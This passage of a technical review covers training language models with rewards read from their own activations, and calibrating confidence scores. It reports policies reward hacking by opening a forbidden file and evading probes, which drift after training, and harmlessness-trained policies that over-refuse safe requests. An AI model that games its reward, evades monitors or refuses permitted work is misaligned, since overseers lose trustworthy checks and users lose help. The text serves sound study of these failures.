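Neither design collapsed, but the accuracy gains could be due to chance. The test set had 500 problems with 16 outputs each, and outputs for the same problem are not independent because some problems are much easier than others. Treating all 8,000 outputs as independent makes the 2.8-point gain from multiplication look highly significant. With one output per problem, the project reports a p-value of about 0.18, meaning that chance alone would produce a gain this large about 18% of the time. This appears to be one-sided; the usual two-sided value would be about twice as large. The evidence for the selector's 1.5-point gain is weaker still. Neither calculation accounts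 for the possibility that retraining the same design would produce a somewhat better or worse policy.

The drop in the number of answers under the selector is too large to be sampling noise. Yeung and Ramaswamy describe it as a policy that commits early and gets the answer right, but an average of 0.91 answers per output means that at least 9% of outputs contained no answer. The cause is also unclear. If training outputs stopped after the first answer, the selector could not have favored outputs with fewer answers.

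*Drop the Act* used a stricter filter on larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A correct answer received no reward if a probe detected too much padding written after the model had settled on its answer. Padding decreased on all four tasks, and on programming problems the fixed probe still detected it perfectly after training. But padding is a feature of the text's form, so a probe for correctness might not stay as accurate.

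The project also describes a design that uses the average score of the *other* answers to the same problem as the baseline. This gives the policy no incentive to raise the score, for the reason derived for value heads. Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code but never trained a policy with it, so they call it safe based on theory. The closest experimental support comes from Choi and colleagues, who also take each answer's baseline from another answer.

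Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude from these designs that, as a general rule, the less the probe influences training, the better the result. Their experiments support a narrower claim, because the two failed runs had no checker in the reward and both combined designs had one. The checker may therefore have mattered more than how much the probe influenced training. Testing the rule would require varying the weight of the probe's score while keeping the checker's role the same.

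### Robot policies

The choice between monitoring a score and acting on it also arises for robot controllers. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, predicted failures of OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They fitted a predictor to sparse features of its activations in simulated household tasks. They also restarted the simulation from saved moments to estimate the point after which the robot could no longer recover. Before that point, the predictor separated eventual failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.71. At one threshold, it gave a timely warning for 55% of failures and a false alarm in 25% of successful attempts. The researchers leave using such features as rewards to future work.

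*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.991 on a different robot model. It too uses the features to detect and explain failures, not to correct them.

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a 2026 robot study, used internal features to choose actions. In a small pilot with the robot policy Octo-Base, some features were associated with success. The study then generated several candidate movement sequences and carried out the one whose features scored highest. The experiment involved no training, so the policy could not learn to exploit the score.

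The method found sequences with much higher scores than randomly chosen ones, but the robot succeeded from only one of four starting situations. The unmodified policy succeeded from all four, and the study's own sampling procedure without the feature score succeeded from three. Choosing sequences at random, or by randomly chosen features, also succeeded from one. With so few trials, chance alone could explain these differences. There is no sign that the feature score helped, but the results don't show that it did more harm than any other way of overriding the policy's own choice.

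## Rewarding a model with scores read from its own activations

When Yeung and Ramaswamy made a probe's score the only reward, the score rose to 0.99 and accuracy collapsed. Two 2026 studies from Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, also trained policies on scores read from activations, and most of their policies improved. One study rewarded a model for correcting its own false claims. The other penalised cheating and harmful answers, and measured what the probes could still detect after training.

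### Correcting unsupported claims

A program can check an equation, but checking a claim about a court case takes a web search and some judgement, and reinforcement learning needs thousands of verdicts per update. In *Features as Rewards*, the Goodfire team collected verdicts once, before reinforcement learning began. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, checked about 5 million claims in answers by Gemma-3-12B-IT and graded Gemma's attempts to correct the false ones. The team then trained four probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations.

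With Gemma as the policy, training works as follows:

1. The policy writes a long answer to a factual question. One probe marks where each claim begins and ends, and another estimates the probability that the claim is unsupported.
2. If this probability is at least 0.7, a separate prompt asks the policy to keep the claim, withdraw it or correct it. The policy writes 32 responses.
3. A probe for corrections or a probe for withdrawals estimates the probability that each response deals with the error. This score is the reward, provided that the starting model, acting as a judge, finds the response legible and specific.
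4. Reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for departing too far from a reference model.

The probes that supply the reward are confidence heads for finished responses. They are larger than linear probes and use attention to combine information from many tokens. During training, all four probes read activations from a frozen copy of the starting model as it processes the policy's text. Changes to the policy's own activations don't affect the score of a given text, so the policy can raise its reward only by writing different text.

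The main result is a 58% fall in unsupported claims, but this figure is for the policy and the probes working together. The table shows the study's results for the average answer from three runs.

| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer | Reduction so far |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| Corrections inserted while the policy writes | 9.6 | 45% |
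| Successful corrections and withdrawals deducted | 7.4 | 58% |

The largest gain comes from inserting corrections into the unfinished answer, because the policy then makes fewer false claims in the rest of it. The starting model also benefits from these corrections. With the same probes but no reinforcement learning, its reduction was about 31%, so training accounts for a little under half of the total reduction.

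The final count also adds back true claims that the policy wrongly withdrew or changed. The reward gave no credit for keeping a claim that the probe had flagged by mistake. The policy kept about 37% of these claims before training and almost none afterwards, which loses about one true claim per answer. Gemini also both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers, so the evaluation could miss any errors that the probes had learned from it. The team checked more than 500 examples by hand.

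Scoring responses with the probes for the first 300 updates cost $3,818 in computing. At $35 per thousand web searches, having Gemini grade the same 9.8 million responses would have cost at least $344,064, about 90 times as much. This comparison leaves out the probes' labels, which would have cost roughly $58,000 at the same price with one search per request. With the labels included, Gemini would still have cost five or six times as much, and the labels can be reused.

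### Whether the probes still worked

The probe that flags claims still worked well on the trained policy's activations, but its score was never part of the reward. It caught 62% of the unsupported claims in the starting model's answers and 61% of those in the trained policy's. Of the claims it flagged in the trained policy's answers, 88% were unsupported.

For the probes that did supply the reward, the team used their scores to choose among 32 responses to each flagged claim. The trained policy fixed or properly withdrew about 55% of the unsupported claims that the probe had flagged, whether the scores came from its own activations or from the frozen copy's. Users can therefore run the policy without keeping a second network. However, this isn't a very sensitive test of the probes. A single response succeeded 52% of the time, so even a fairly bad choice among the 32 might have gone unnoticed.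 The test also doesn't measure calibration.

*Features as Rewards* takes the result as a sign that changing behaviour is far easier than changing representations. The experiment can't show that, because with the frozen copy, changing representations earned no reward. It does show that about 360 updates of training on text did not ruin the probes as a side effect.

### Two ways to lower a score

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, compare policies that can lower a score by changing their activations with policies that can't. Suppose a probe gives answer $y$ to a question the score $c_\theta(y)$ for something unwanted, such as cheating, and training penalises the expected score. If the probe reads the policy's own activations, the policy's weights $\theta$ affect both the score and the probability $\pi_\theta(y)$ of the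 answer. The product rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,c_\theta(y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_y\left[c_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]}_{\text{sampling term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_y\left[\nabla_\theta c_\theta(y)\right]}_{\text{scoring term}}.$$

Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, to reduce the penalty. The sampling term makes high-scoring answers less likely. The scoring term changes the activations so that the same answer gets a lower score.

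Suppose a policy cheats 40% of the time, and the probe gives 0.9 to cheating answers and 0.1 to honest ones. The expected score is $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.42$. If the policy cuts its cheating to 10%, the expected score falls to 0.18. It also falls to 0.18 if the policy cheats as often as before but its activations change so that the probe gives cheating answers only 0.3. The penalty is the same in both cases, so it does not favor the policy that cheats less.

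A stop-gradient on the score removes the scoring term, but the sampling term still changes the trunk. The probe reads the changed trunk at the next update, so the same text can get a different score, though only as a side effect. If the score comes from a frozen copy of the trunk and probe, the scoring term is zero and the score of a given text never changes during training. The policy's own activations can still change, which matters if the probe will be applied to them later.

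### Five levels of monitoring

If a probe fails after training, the information it used to detect may have moved rather than disappeared. Fel and colleagues therefore test for it at five levels, each of which keeps less of the original monitor:

| Level | What does the monitoring |
|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe, unchanged |
| 2 | A linear probe refitted at the same layer |
| 3 | A nonlinear probe refitted at the same layer |
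| 4 | A probe at a different layer |
| 5 | A different model that reads the input or output |

Success at level 5 says nothing about the policy's activations, since the other model may work everything out from the text.

In the clearest case where only a nonlinear probe worked, Fel and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise birds while using LEACE to remove linear information about the background from layer 9. At that layer, the original probe's AUROC for telling land from water fell to 0.44 and a refitted linear probe reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. The average activations for the two backgrounds had become equal, but the activations still spread out in different directions around that average. Linear probes could read the background again within two layers, so the network had kept the information.

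### A penalty for opening a forbidden file

*Reward hacking* means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. Fel and colleagues built a version of Countdown with an obvious opportunity for it. The policy, Qwen3.5-9B, reads the puzzle's numbers from a file and submits equations. The prompt gives a range that contains the target and forbids the policy from opening a second file, which holds the target itself. A correct solution earns up to 1, whether or not the policy opened that file.

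A probe at layer 19 detects forbidden file access. For each attempt, the program takes the highest score at any token, compares it with the scores of the other attempts at the same puzzle, and subtracts a multiple of the difference from the reward. The researchers tried reading the score from the current policy with a stop-gradient, from the current policy without one, and from a frozen network. The frozen network was a separate 35-billion-parameter model with its own probe, so any advantage it had could come from its size as well as from being frozen.

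With ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts that peeked rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. The same thing happened when a random direction replaced the probe's. Discarding every attempt that peeked before computing the update worked in only one of three runs. All three ways of using the probe nearly eliminated peeking within about ten updates, and honest solving ended at 96% to 98%. Those rates were that high partly because the target was always the lowest number in the range, so the policy could learn to find it without opening the file.

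The benefit carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file, though none of the policies had trained on these puzzles. The starting model peeked at the file in 30% of them and honestly solved 26%. After ordinary GRPO on Countdown, it peeked in 99% and honestly solved 1%. Policies trained with the probe peeked in at most 0.4%. They honestly solved 48% to 60% when the score came from their own activations and 71% when it came from the frozen network.

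To test the probes, the researchers ran old attempts by the starting model through the trained policies. After 150 updates, the original probe's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on the two classes, where 50% is chance) had fallen from 98% to 57% if gradients had passed through the score, and to 87–90% otherwise. A refitted linear probe reached 97–98% in every case. The scoring term therefore changed how the information was encoded but didn't destroy it. The term also wasn't needed to stop the cheating.

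### Harmlessness with no task reward

In another experiment, the probe's score was the whole reward, as in the failed Countdown runs. The policies were Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose tendency to refuse had been removed. The score measured how far each token's activation lay along the direction from the average safe answer to the average harmful one. Training also included a penalty for departing from the starting model, intended to preserve other abilities.

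The closest baseline is *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026), which sends gradients through the score and keeps updating the probe as the policy changes. With a fixed probe, the activations crossed to the safe side of the probe's boundary while the policy continued to give harmful answers. Updating the probe reduced harmful behaviour, sometimes in odd ways. One trained model, asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, gave a recipe for chicken fajitas and called it a "bomb dish".

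Fel and colleagues also compared their method with DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and RAFT, which repeatedly imitates the least harmful of several samples. The table reports results on prompts that were not used to choose the checkpoints. An automatic judge rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, and "probe" is the original probe's AUROC on a fixed set of answers.

| Training | Mistral: harm | Mistral: safe requests answered | Mistral: probe | Llama: harm | Llama: safe requests answered | Llama: probe |
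|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 91% | 0.87 | 0.72 | 89% | 0.87 |
| DPO | 0.38 | 91% | 0.86 | 0.52 | 90% | 0.87 |
| RAFT | 0.24 | 86% | 0.87 | 0.69 | 84% | 0.87 |
| Updated probe, gradients through score | 0.21 | 91% | 0.64 | 0.30 | 86% | 0.52 |
| Score as reward, current policy | 0.01 | 72% | 0.84 | 0.02 | 73% | 0.85 |
| Score as reward, frozen copy | 0.01 | 67% | 0.84 | 0.03 | 81% | 0.85 |

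Using the score as a reward almost eliminated harmful answers and did little damage to the original probe. Fel and colleagues describe the side effect as a few more refusals, but this understates it for Mistral, which failed to answer a third of the safe requests when the frozen copy supplied the reward. Each setting had only one run.

Reading the current policy gave nearly the same results as reading a frozen copy, so blocking the gradient seems to matter much more for preserving the original probe than freezing the reader does. Further support comes from a run in which Fel and colleagues used the frozen copy but added a loss whose gradients passed through the original probe on the policy's own activations. With the added loss, the probe's AUROC on Mistral was 0.67 instead of 0.82, and on Llama it was 0.74 instead of 0.84.

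A refitted linear probe reached 0.84 to 0.86 after 50 updates, even when gradients had passed through the score. In a longer run on Mistral, the original probe fell to 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones, while refitted linear probes still reached at least 0.83. Nonlinear probes scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher, about the same gain as without a penalty for harm. In both reward experiments, a refitted linear probe was therefore enough to distinguish harmful answers from safe ones.

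The policies' answers became less useful even though the probe still worked. Fel and colleagues continued training with the frozen copy for 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama. The original probe still had an AUROC of about 0.85, and harmfulness stayed near zero. But the answers to harmful requests had turned into long moralising passages or strings of refusal phrases, and the policies answered only 40% and 58% of the safe requests. With the scoring term gone, the sampling term alone made the policies worse.

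### The objection about escaping the detector

Critics of this kind of training argue that a model trained against a detector may learn to escape it instead of changing its behaviour.

*Features as Rewards* replies that a frozen reader and checks on the text made the intended behaviour easier to learn than evasion, but accepts that further training might change this. Fel and colleagues concede that escape happens, but argue that a suitable monitor can detect each form they found. If the information moves to a new direction, a refitted linear probe can find it, and if it becomes nonlinear, a nonlinear probe can.

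The second reply helps only someone who has fresh labels and knows that the old probe needs replacing. It also concerns escape through the activations. Fel and colleagues tested the original probes mainly by running a fixed set of texts through the trained policies. This shows whether the activations for those texts have changed, but not whether the probe is right about the new kinds of text that a policy learns to write for a high reward, which is where the Countdown probe failed. They also say that a policy may escape in other ways, such as by spreading information over several layers or tokens, and that results for the largest models and longest training runs are still unknown.

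### Why these rewards held up better than the Countdown probe

The experiments differ in too many ways for a clean comparison.

| Experiment | Policy's parameters | Network the probe reads | Separate task reward | Property scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, score alone | 0.5 billion | copy of the policy, reloaded between rounds | no | correct answer |
| Correcting claims | 12 billion | frozen starting model | no | successful correction or withdrawal |
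| Forbidden file | 9 billion | current policy or frozen 35-billion-parameter model | yes | forbidden file access |
| Harmless answers | 7 and 8 billion | current policy or frozen starting model | no | harmful content |

The scoring term can't explain the Countdown collapse, because no gradient passed through the score there either. Reloading the copy between rounds may have contributed, since it let changes in the policy's activations affect later scores. But Goodfire's policies also improved when the score came from their current activations. Nobody repeated the Countdown runs with a copy that stayed frozen, so the effect of reloading is unknown.

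Updating the probe is a separate choice from updating the trunk it reads. Libon and colleagues found that a fixed probe fails and an updated one works, whereas fixed probes succeeded in *Features as Rewards*. The difference is probably due to the scoring term. If gradients can push activations across the probe's decision boundary, the probe has to be updated as they move. A probe that reads a frozen copy of the trunk can stay fixed, because the activations for a given text don't change. Updating it might still help with new kinds of text, but only if the new labels include them.

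A task reward probably helped prevent collapse in the forbidden-file experiment, because a policy that produced nonsense to keep the probe's score low would have lost the reward for solving the puzzle. The Countdown designs that kept the checker in the reward didn't collapse either. But the other two Goodfire experiments had no separate task reward, so one isn't always necessary, at least in runs of that length. Fel and colleagues didn't measure the task reward's contribution by running the forbidden-file penalty without it.

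The property being scored may matter most. A policy can avoid a forbidden file or refuse a harmful request without learning anything new, and the starting model already left the file alone in about 85% of attempts. In Countdown, the policy has to get the arithmetic right to score well honestly, and imitating the style of correct answers may be easier. In *Features as Rewards*, the policy also learned the easier behaviour first, which was to withdraw a claim without needing to know the right answer. In the first 60 updates, the share of caught errors that it properly withdrew rose from 13% to 50%, while the share it corrected fell from 4% to under 3%. The team had anticipated this, so it capped the reward for withdrawals at 0.65 and adjusted it during training to favour corrections. By the end, the policy corrected about 17% of the errors with a single response.

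The choice of checkpoint also makes the harmlessness results look more different from Countdown than they are. Fel and colleagues reported the least harmful checkpoint that kept 95% of the starting model's general ability and answered at least 80% of one set of safe requests. If Yeung and Ramaswamy had chosen a checkpoint by measured accuracy, they could have stopped their late-start run after 20 steps, before accuracy began to fall. Both methods got worse with further training, and detecting this required a measure other than the probe's score.

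Goodfire's policies were also 14 to 24 times larger than the Countdown policy. Larger models may represent the relevant property more clearly, but they may also be better at finding text that the probe overrates. The probes differed too, since the Countdown probe read a single token while the probes for correcting claims used attention. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that probes that read only the last token, or average over all tokens, were easy to evade as responses grew longer, and used attention to combine tokens instead. But attention can't be essential, since simple directions worked in Fel and colleagues' experiments. None of these studies trained policies of several sizes on the same Countdown score, which would separate the effect of size from the other differences.

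## Heads, stated confidence and separate networks compared after reinforcement learning

Builders can use a confidence head, have the policy write its confidence as a number, or have a separate network judge the answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested all three on policies trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B.

### A reward for the stated number

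A reward for correctness alone gives a policy no reason to state its confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the policy write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a stated confidence of 0.7, a right answer earns $1 - 0.09 = 0.91$ and a wrong one $-0.49$.

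If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any given answer, the average reward is highest when the policy's stated probability $q$ equals $p$, the true probability that the answer is right. The average reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the policy also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the policy states 0.7 and 0.40 if it states 1. An answer with a 40% chance can't earn more than 0.16 on average.

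Without the correctness term in the reward, a policy has no incentive to answer correctly, because it can get zero squared error by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and assigning it a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a policy on squared error alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to zero.

Replacing the squared error with cross-entropy can have the same effect, although cross-entropy is also strictly proper. A calibrated answer with a 40% chance of being correct then earns $0.4 - 0.67 = -0.27$ on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence. In a toy guessing task, the policy learned to give an invalid answer almost every time. On real questions, the cross-entropy version didn't collapse, but it did slightly worse than RLCR.

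### Results in the training domain

Damani and colleagues trained one pair of policies on maths problems and another on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. In each pair, they trained one policy with RLCR and the other for correctness alone. The RLCR policies were almost as accurate as the others, scoring 62.1% against 63.0% on HotpotQA and 72.7% against 72.9% in maths.

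They then applied several estimators to the correctness-trained policy. The probe is linear and reads the last layer. The separate classifiers are full copies of the starting model, fine-tuned to predict correctness from the question and the policy's solution. "Answer probability" is the average probability the policy assigned to the tokens of its answer.

| Estimator | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: Brier | Maths: AUROC | Maths: ECE | Maths: Brier |
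|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, correctness-trained policy | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Separate classifier, cross-entropy | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Separate classifier, squared error | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Answer probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
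| Stated number, RLCR policy | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Stated number, RLCR after fine-tuning | – | – | – | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The estimators in all but the two RLCR rows score the same answers. Of the estimators trained on labels, the classifiers clearly beat the probe. On HotpotQA, the probe did no better than always predicting the policy's accuracy, which would give a Brier score of 0.23.

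A head could probably do better than this. Damani and colleagues tried only a linear probe on the last layer, whereas the Countdown probe, which ranked answers far better, used a middle layer. But the Countdown result comes from a narrow task and a much smaller model, so it doesn't show that a better head would have matched the classifiers here.

On HotpotQA, the RLCR policy's stated confidence ranked answers about as well as the classifiers did, given error margins of about 0.04, and was better calibrated. In maths, the classifiers ranked answers better. RLCR ranked them as well only when Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model before RLCR training on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

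Answer probability needs no training, yet it had the highest AUROC on HotpotQA. Its calibration was poor, but remapping the scores using a few labelled examples might have fixed much of that. In maths, its AUROC was close to chance. The policy usually reaches an answer during its reasoning, then mostly copies it into the final answer.

### Results outside the training domain

The same estimators did much worse on datasets from other domains. The table gives averages over six datasets for the HotpotQA policies and five for the maths policies.

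| Estimator | Trained on HotpotQA: AUROC | Trained on HotpotQA: ECE | Trained on HotpotQA: Brier | Trained on maths: AUROC | Trained on maths: ECE | Trained on maths: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, correctness-trained policy | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Linear probe | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Separate classifier, cross-entropy | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
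| Separate classifier, squared error | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Answer probability | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Stated number, RLCR policy | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Stated number, RLCR after fine-tuning | – | – | – | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

A constant confidence of 0.5 would get a Brier score of 0.25, and on average neither the probe nor either classifier did better. RLCR did better after training on HotpotQA, but after training on maths only the fine-tuned version did, and only slightly. However, that version was less accurate outside maths than plain RLCR, at 43.8% against 50.9%. It had started putting arbitrary numbers in the answer field, and a one-line warning in the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

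The results behind these averages differ widely between datasets. The HotpotQA probe had an ECE of 0.81 on CommonsenseQA, where the policy was right 91% of the time, so its scores must have been around 0.1. This may be because Damani and colleagues had removed the relevant paragraphs from many HotpotQA training questions. The probe could learn from these that missing evidence usually meant a wrong answer, and CommonsenseQA questions come with no paragraphs. Low scores happened to suit SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions where accuracy was 12%, and the probe's Brier score there was 0.14, better than RLCR's 0.24.

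RLCR's advantage outside its training domain might come from writing an analysis of its uncertainty, from continual adjustment to an improving policy, or from sharing representations with the part of the model that solves the problem. Damani and colleagues suggest all three but test only the first separately. When the HotpotQA-trained RLCR policy skipped the analysis, its Brier score outside the domain rose from 0.21 to 0.26, far below the 0.41 of a correctness-trained policy that did write one. Most of the benefit therefore came from the reward. Nobody trained a confidence head with the same reward schedule, a comparison that would show whether the benefit depends on writing a number.

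### The claim that accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that methods like RLCR pay for calibration with accuracy because the two gradients point in opposing directions. Give each possible answer $y$ a confidence $\phi(y)$, and let $C$ be the policy's average confidence and $A$ its accuracy on a question. A calibration loss $\ell(C, A)$ penalises the gap between them. For an overconfident policy, with $C > A$, they derive

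$$\langle \nabla J_{\text{accuracy}}, \nabla J_{\text{calibration}} \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial C}\,\text{Cov}(\text{correct}, \phi).$$

The brackets denote an inner product that weights parameter changes by their effect on the policy's outputs. If right answers tend to have higher confidence, the covariance is positive and the inner product is negative, so a step that improves one objective harms the other. Intuitively, the policy lowers its average confidence by giving fewer of its confident answers, which are also most likely to be right.

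But the derivation holds $\phi$ fixed for each answer. A policy that writes its confidence can more easily give the same answer with a lower number, which would improve calibration without affecting accuracy.

The derivation also treats $A$ as a constant in the calibration loss, although an overconfident policy can close the gap by becoming more accurate. If the loss is $(C-A)^2$ and its gradient includes the effect on $A$, the product becomes

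$$2(C-A)\,A(1-A)(1-\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the average confidence of right answers minus that of wrong ones. Since $\Delta$ can't exceed 1, this is never negative for an overconfident policy, and the conflict disappears. RLCR's squared error behaves similarly. If right answers have a confidence of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.85, the penalties are 0.0025 and 0.7225, so the calibration term itself favours the right answers.

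RLCR has a credit assignment problem. A right answer stated with 0.3 confidence earns a reward of 0.51, while one stated with 0.9 confidence earns 0.99. GRPO gives every token in an output the same credit, so if most of the group is right and confident, training makes the reasoning behind the less confident answer less likely, even though nothing was wrong with it.

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), avoids this by crediting the two parts of the output separately. The reasoning and answer tokens get credit for correctness, and the confidence tokens get credit for being close to a target. The target is the average of the answer's own correctness (1 or 0) and the share of correct answers in its group.

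This target doesn't quite reward calibration. If six of eight answers are right, the target is 0.875 for each right answer and 0.375 for each wrong one. DCPO penalises the absolute distance between the stated confidence and the target, and the average distance is smallest when the stated confidence equals the median target. A policy that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones therefore does best by stating 0.875, although 0.75 would be calibrated.

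### Whether RLCR costs accuracy

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with each method and averaged the results over five maths benchmarks. Accuracy was 60.4% with GRPO, 60.8% with DCPO and 56.5% with RLCR. ECE was 0.372 for the confidence numbers that the GRPO policy wrote, 0.128 for DCPO and 0.139 for RLCR.

The accuracy loss is less certain than it looks because about three quarters of it came from two editions of AIME, a competition with only 30 problems a year. The GRPO policy's accuracy also fell to 57.4% when it was prompted to state a confidence, as in RLCR.

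Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained the same model with RLCR and with DCPO and found no such loss of accuracy. Over eight maths benchmarks, accuracy was 64.2% after training for correctness alone, 65.3% with RLCR and 64.7% with DCPO. On the 2024 AIME, where Ma and colleagues had found the largest loss, the model scored 59.5% with RLCR and 52.9% with correctness training. DCPO had a lower ECE than RLCR (0.122 against 0.145) but also a lower AUROC (0.782 against 0.824). A loss of accuracy may depend on details of the training setup, but it isn't inherent in RLCR.

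Ma and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on the GRPO policy's outputs. Its average AUROC was 0.575, which they take as a sign that reinforcement learning distorts the model's internal representation so much that estimators fitted afterwards don't work. But the classifier's inputs were the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, not that representation. It was also a weak baseline, since multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the output gave an AUROC of 0.749 on the same policy. Its training label was the average accuracy for the question, so it wasn't trained to separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

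### The conflict argument applied to a head

The argument doesn't apply to a head with a stop-gradient. The head's loss changes only $w$ and $b$, and the policy's accuracy depends on neither, so the inner product of the two gradients is exactly zero. The stop-gradient also prevents the head from improving the trunk's representation of correctness.

DCPO's separation is weaker than a stop-gradient. Ma and colleagues write that neither objective's gradients affect the other, but the same weights produce both the reasoning tokens and the confidence tokens, so an update aimed at the confidence tokens can also change the reasoning.

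The argument also does not show that the gradient of a jointly trained head opposes accuracy, because the head can lower its score for an answer without making the answer less likely.

### A policy that writes only a few numbers

A head also avoids a problem specific to written confidence. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce numbers that the policy writes, and models start by writing a narrow range of them. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three models and found that fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong.

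Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the policy writes number $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for writing it, and $\bar{u}$ the average reward over all the numbers. The gradient for the raw score of number $i$ is

$$\pi_i(u_i - \bar{u}).$$

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, but the policy states a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of cases and 0.3 in the other 1%. The gradient in favour of 0.3 is then about 0.004. If the policy stated each number half the time, the gradient would be about 0.106, or 25 times as large.

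If a head with a sigmoid output assigns 0.95 to attempts that succeed 30% of the time, its cross-entropy gradient with respect to the logit, $p - y$, averages $0.95 - 0.3 = 0.65$. Training therefore lowers the score at once, even if the head has never output 0.3.

The narrow range persisted after RLCR training, with the three most common confidence values still making up about 68% of responses to maths problems. Accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but average confidence was less than 10 points lower.

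Before reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, fine-tunes the model on examples with confidence targets spread evenly from 0 to 1. Starting RLCR from this model reduced ECE in maths from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863. In other domains, ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182. Preparing the examples took 50 marked answers to each of about 37,000 questions, so stated confidence can need a lot of extra labelled data too.

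### The probability of "Yes"

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, use a confidence score that falls between a head and a written number. After the model answers an open-ended question, they ask it whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability of "Yes" as the next token, divided by the sum of the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This amounts to a linear head, as Fan and colleagues' two reserved tokens do, but its weights come from the model's ordinary vocabulary. For multiple-choice and classification tasks, they use the probability of the chosen label instead.

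They trained Qwen3-4B in different ways on the same data, which included questions about whether its own answers were correct.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |

Xie and colleagues say that GRPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but in their results AUROC hardly changed and ECE improved. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. The starting model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison shows the effect of further reinforcement learning and can't show how well calibrated the model was before any such training.

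The result for supervised fine-tuning is more useful. Fine-tuning is similar to refitting a head on fresh labels, except that it also changes the whole trunk. Before fine-tuning, most scores were near 0 or 1, and raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of trivia answers scoring below it only from 25% to 31%. After fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%, so a user could choose almost any level of caution.

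### Costs

The table compares the costs of the estimators in Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment.

| Estimator | Extra parameters | Extra work per answer | Labels | Upkeep when the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | a few thousand | almost none | marked answers from the policy | refit the head |
| Stated number | none | 21 tokens, or 157 with an analysis | marks that reinforcement learning already produces | keep the calibration term in the reward |
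| Separate classifier | 7 billion | a second network reads the question and the solution | marked answers from the policy | fine-tune the classifier again |

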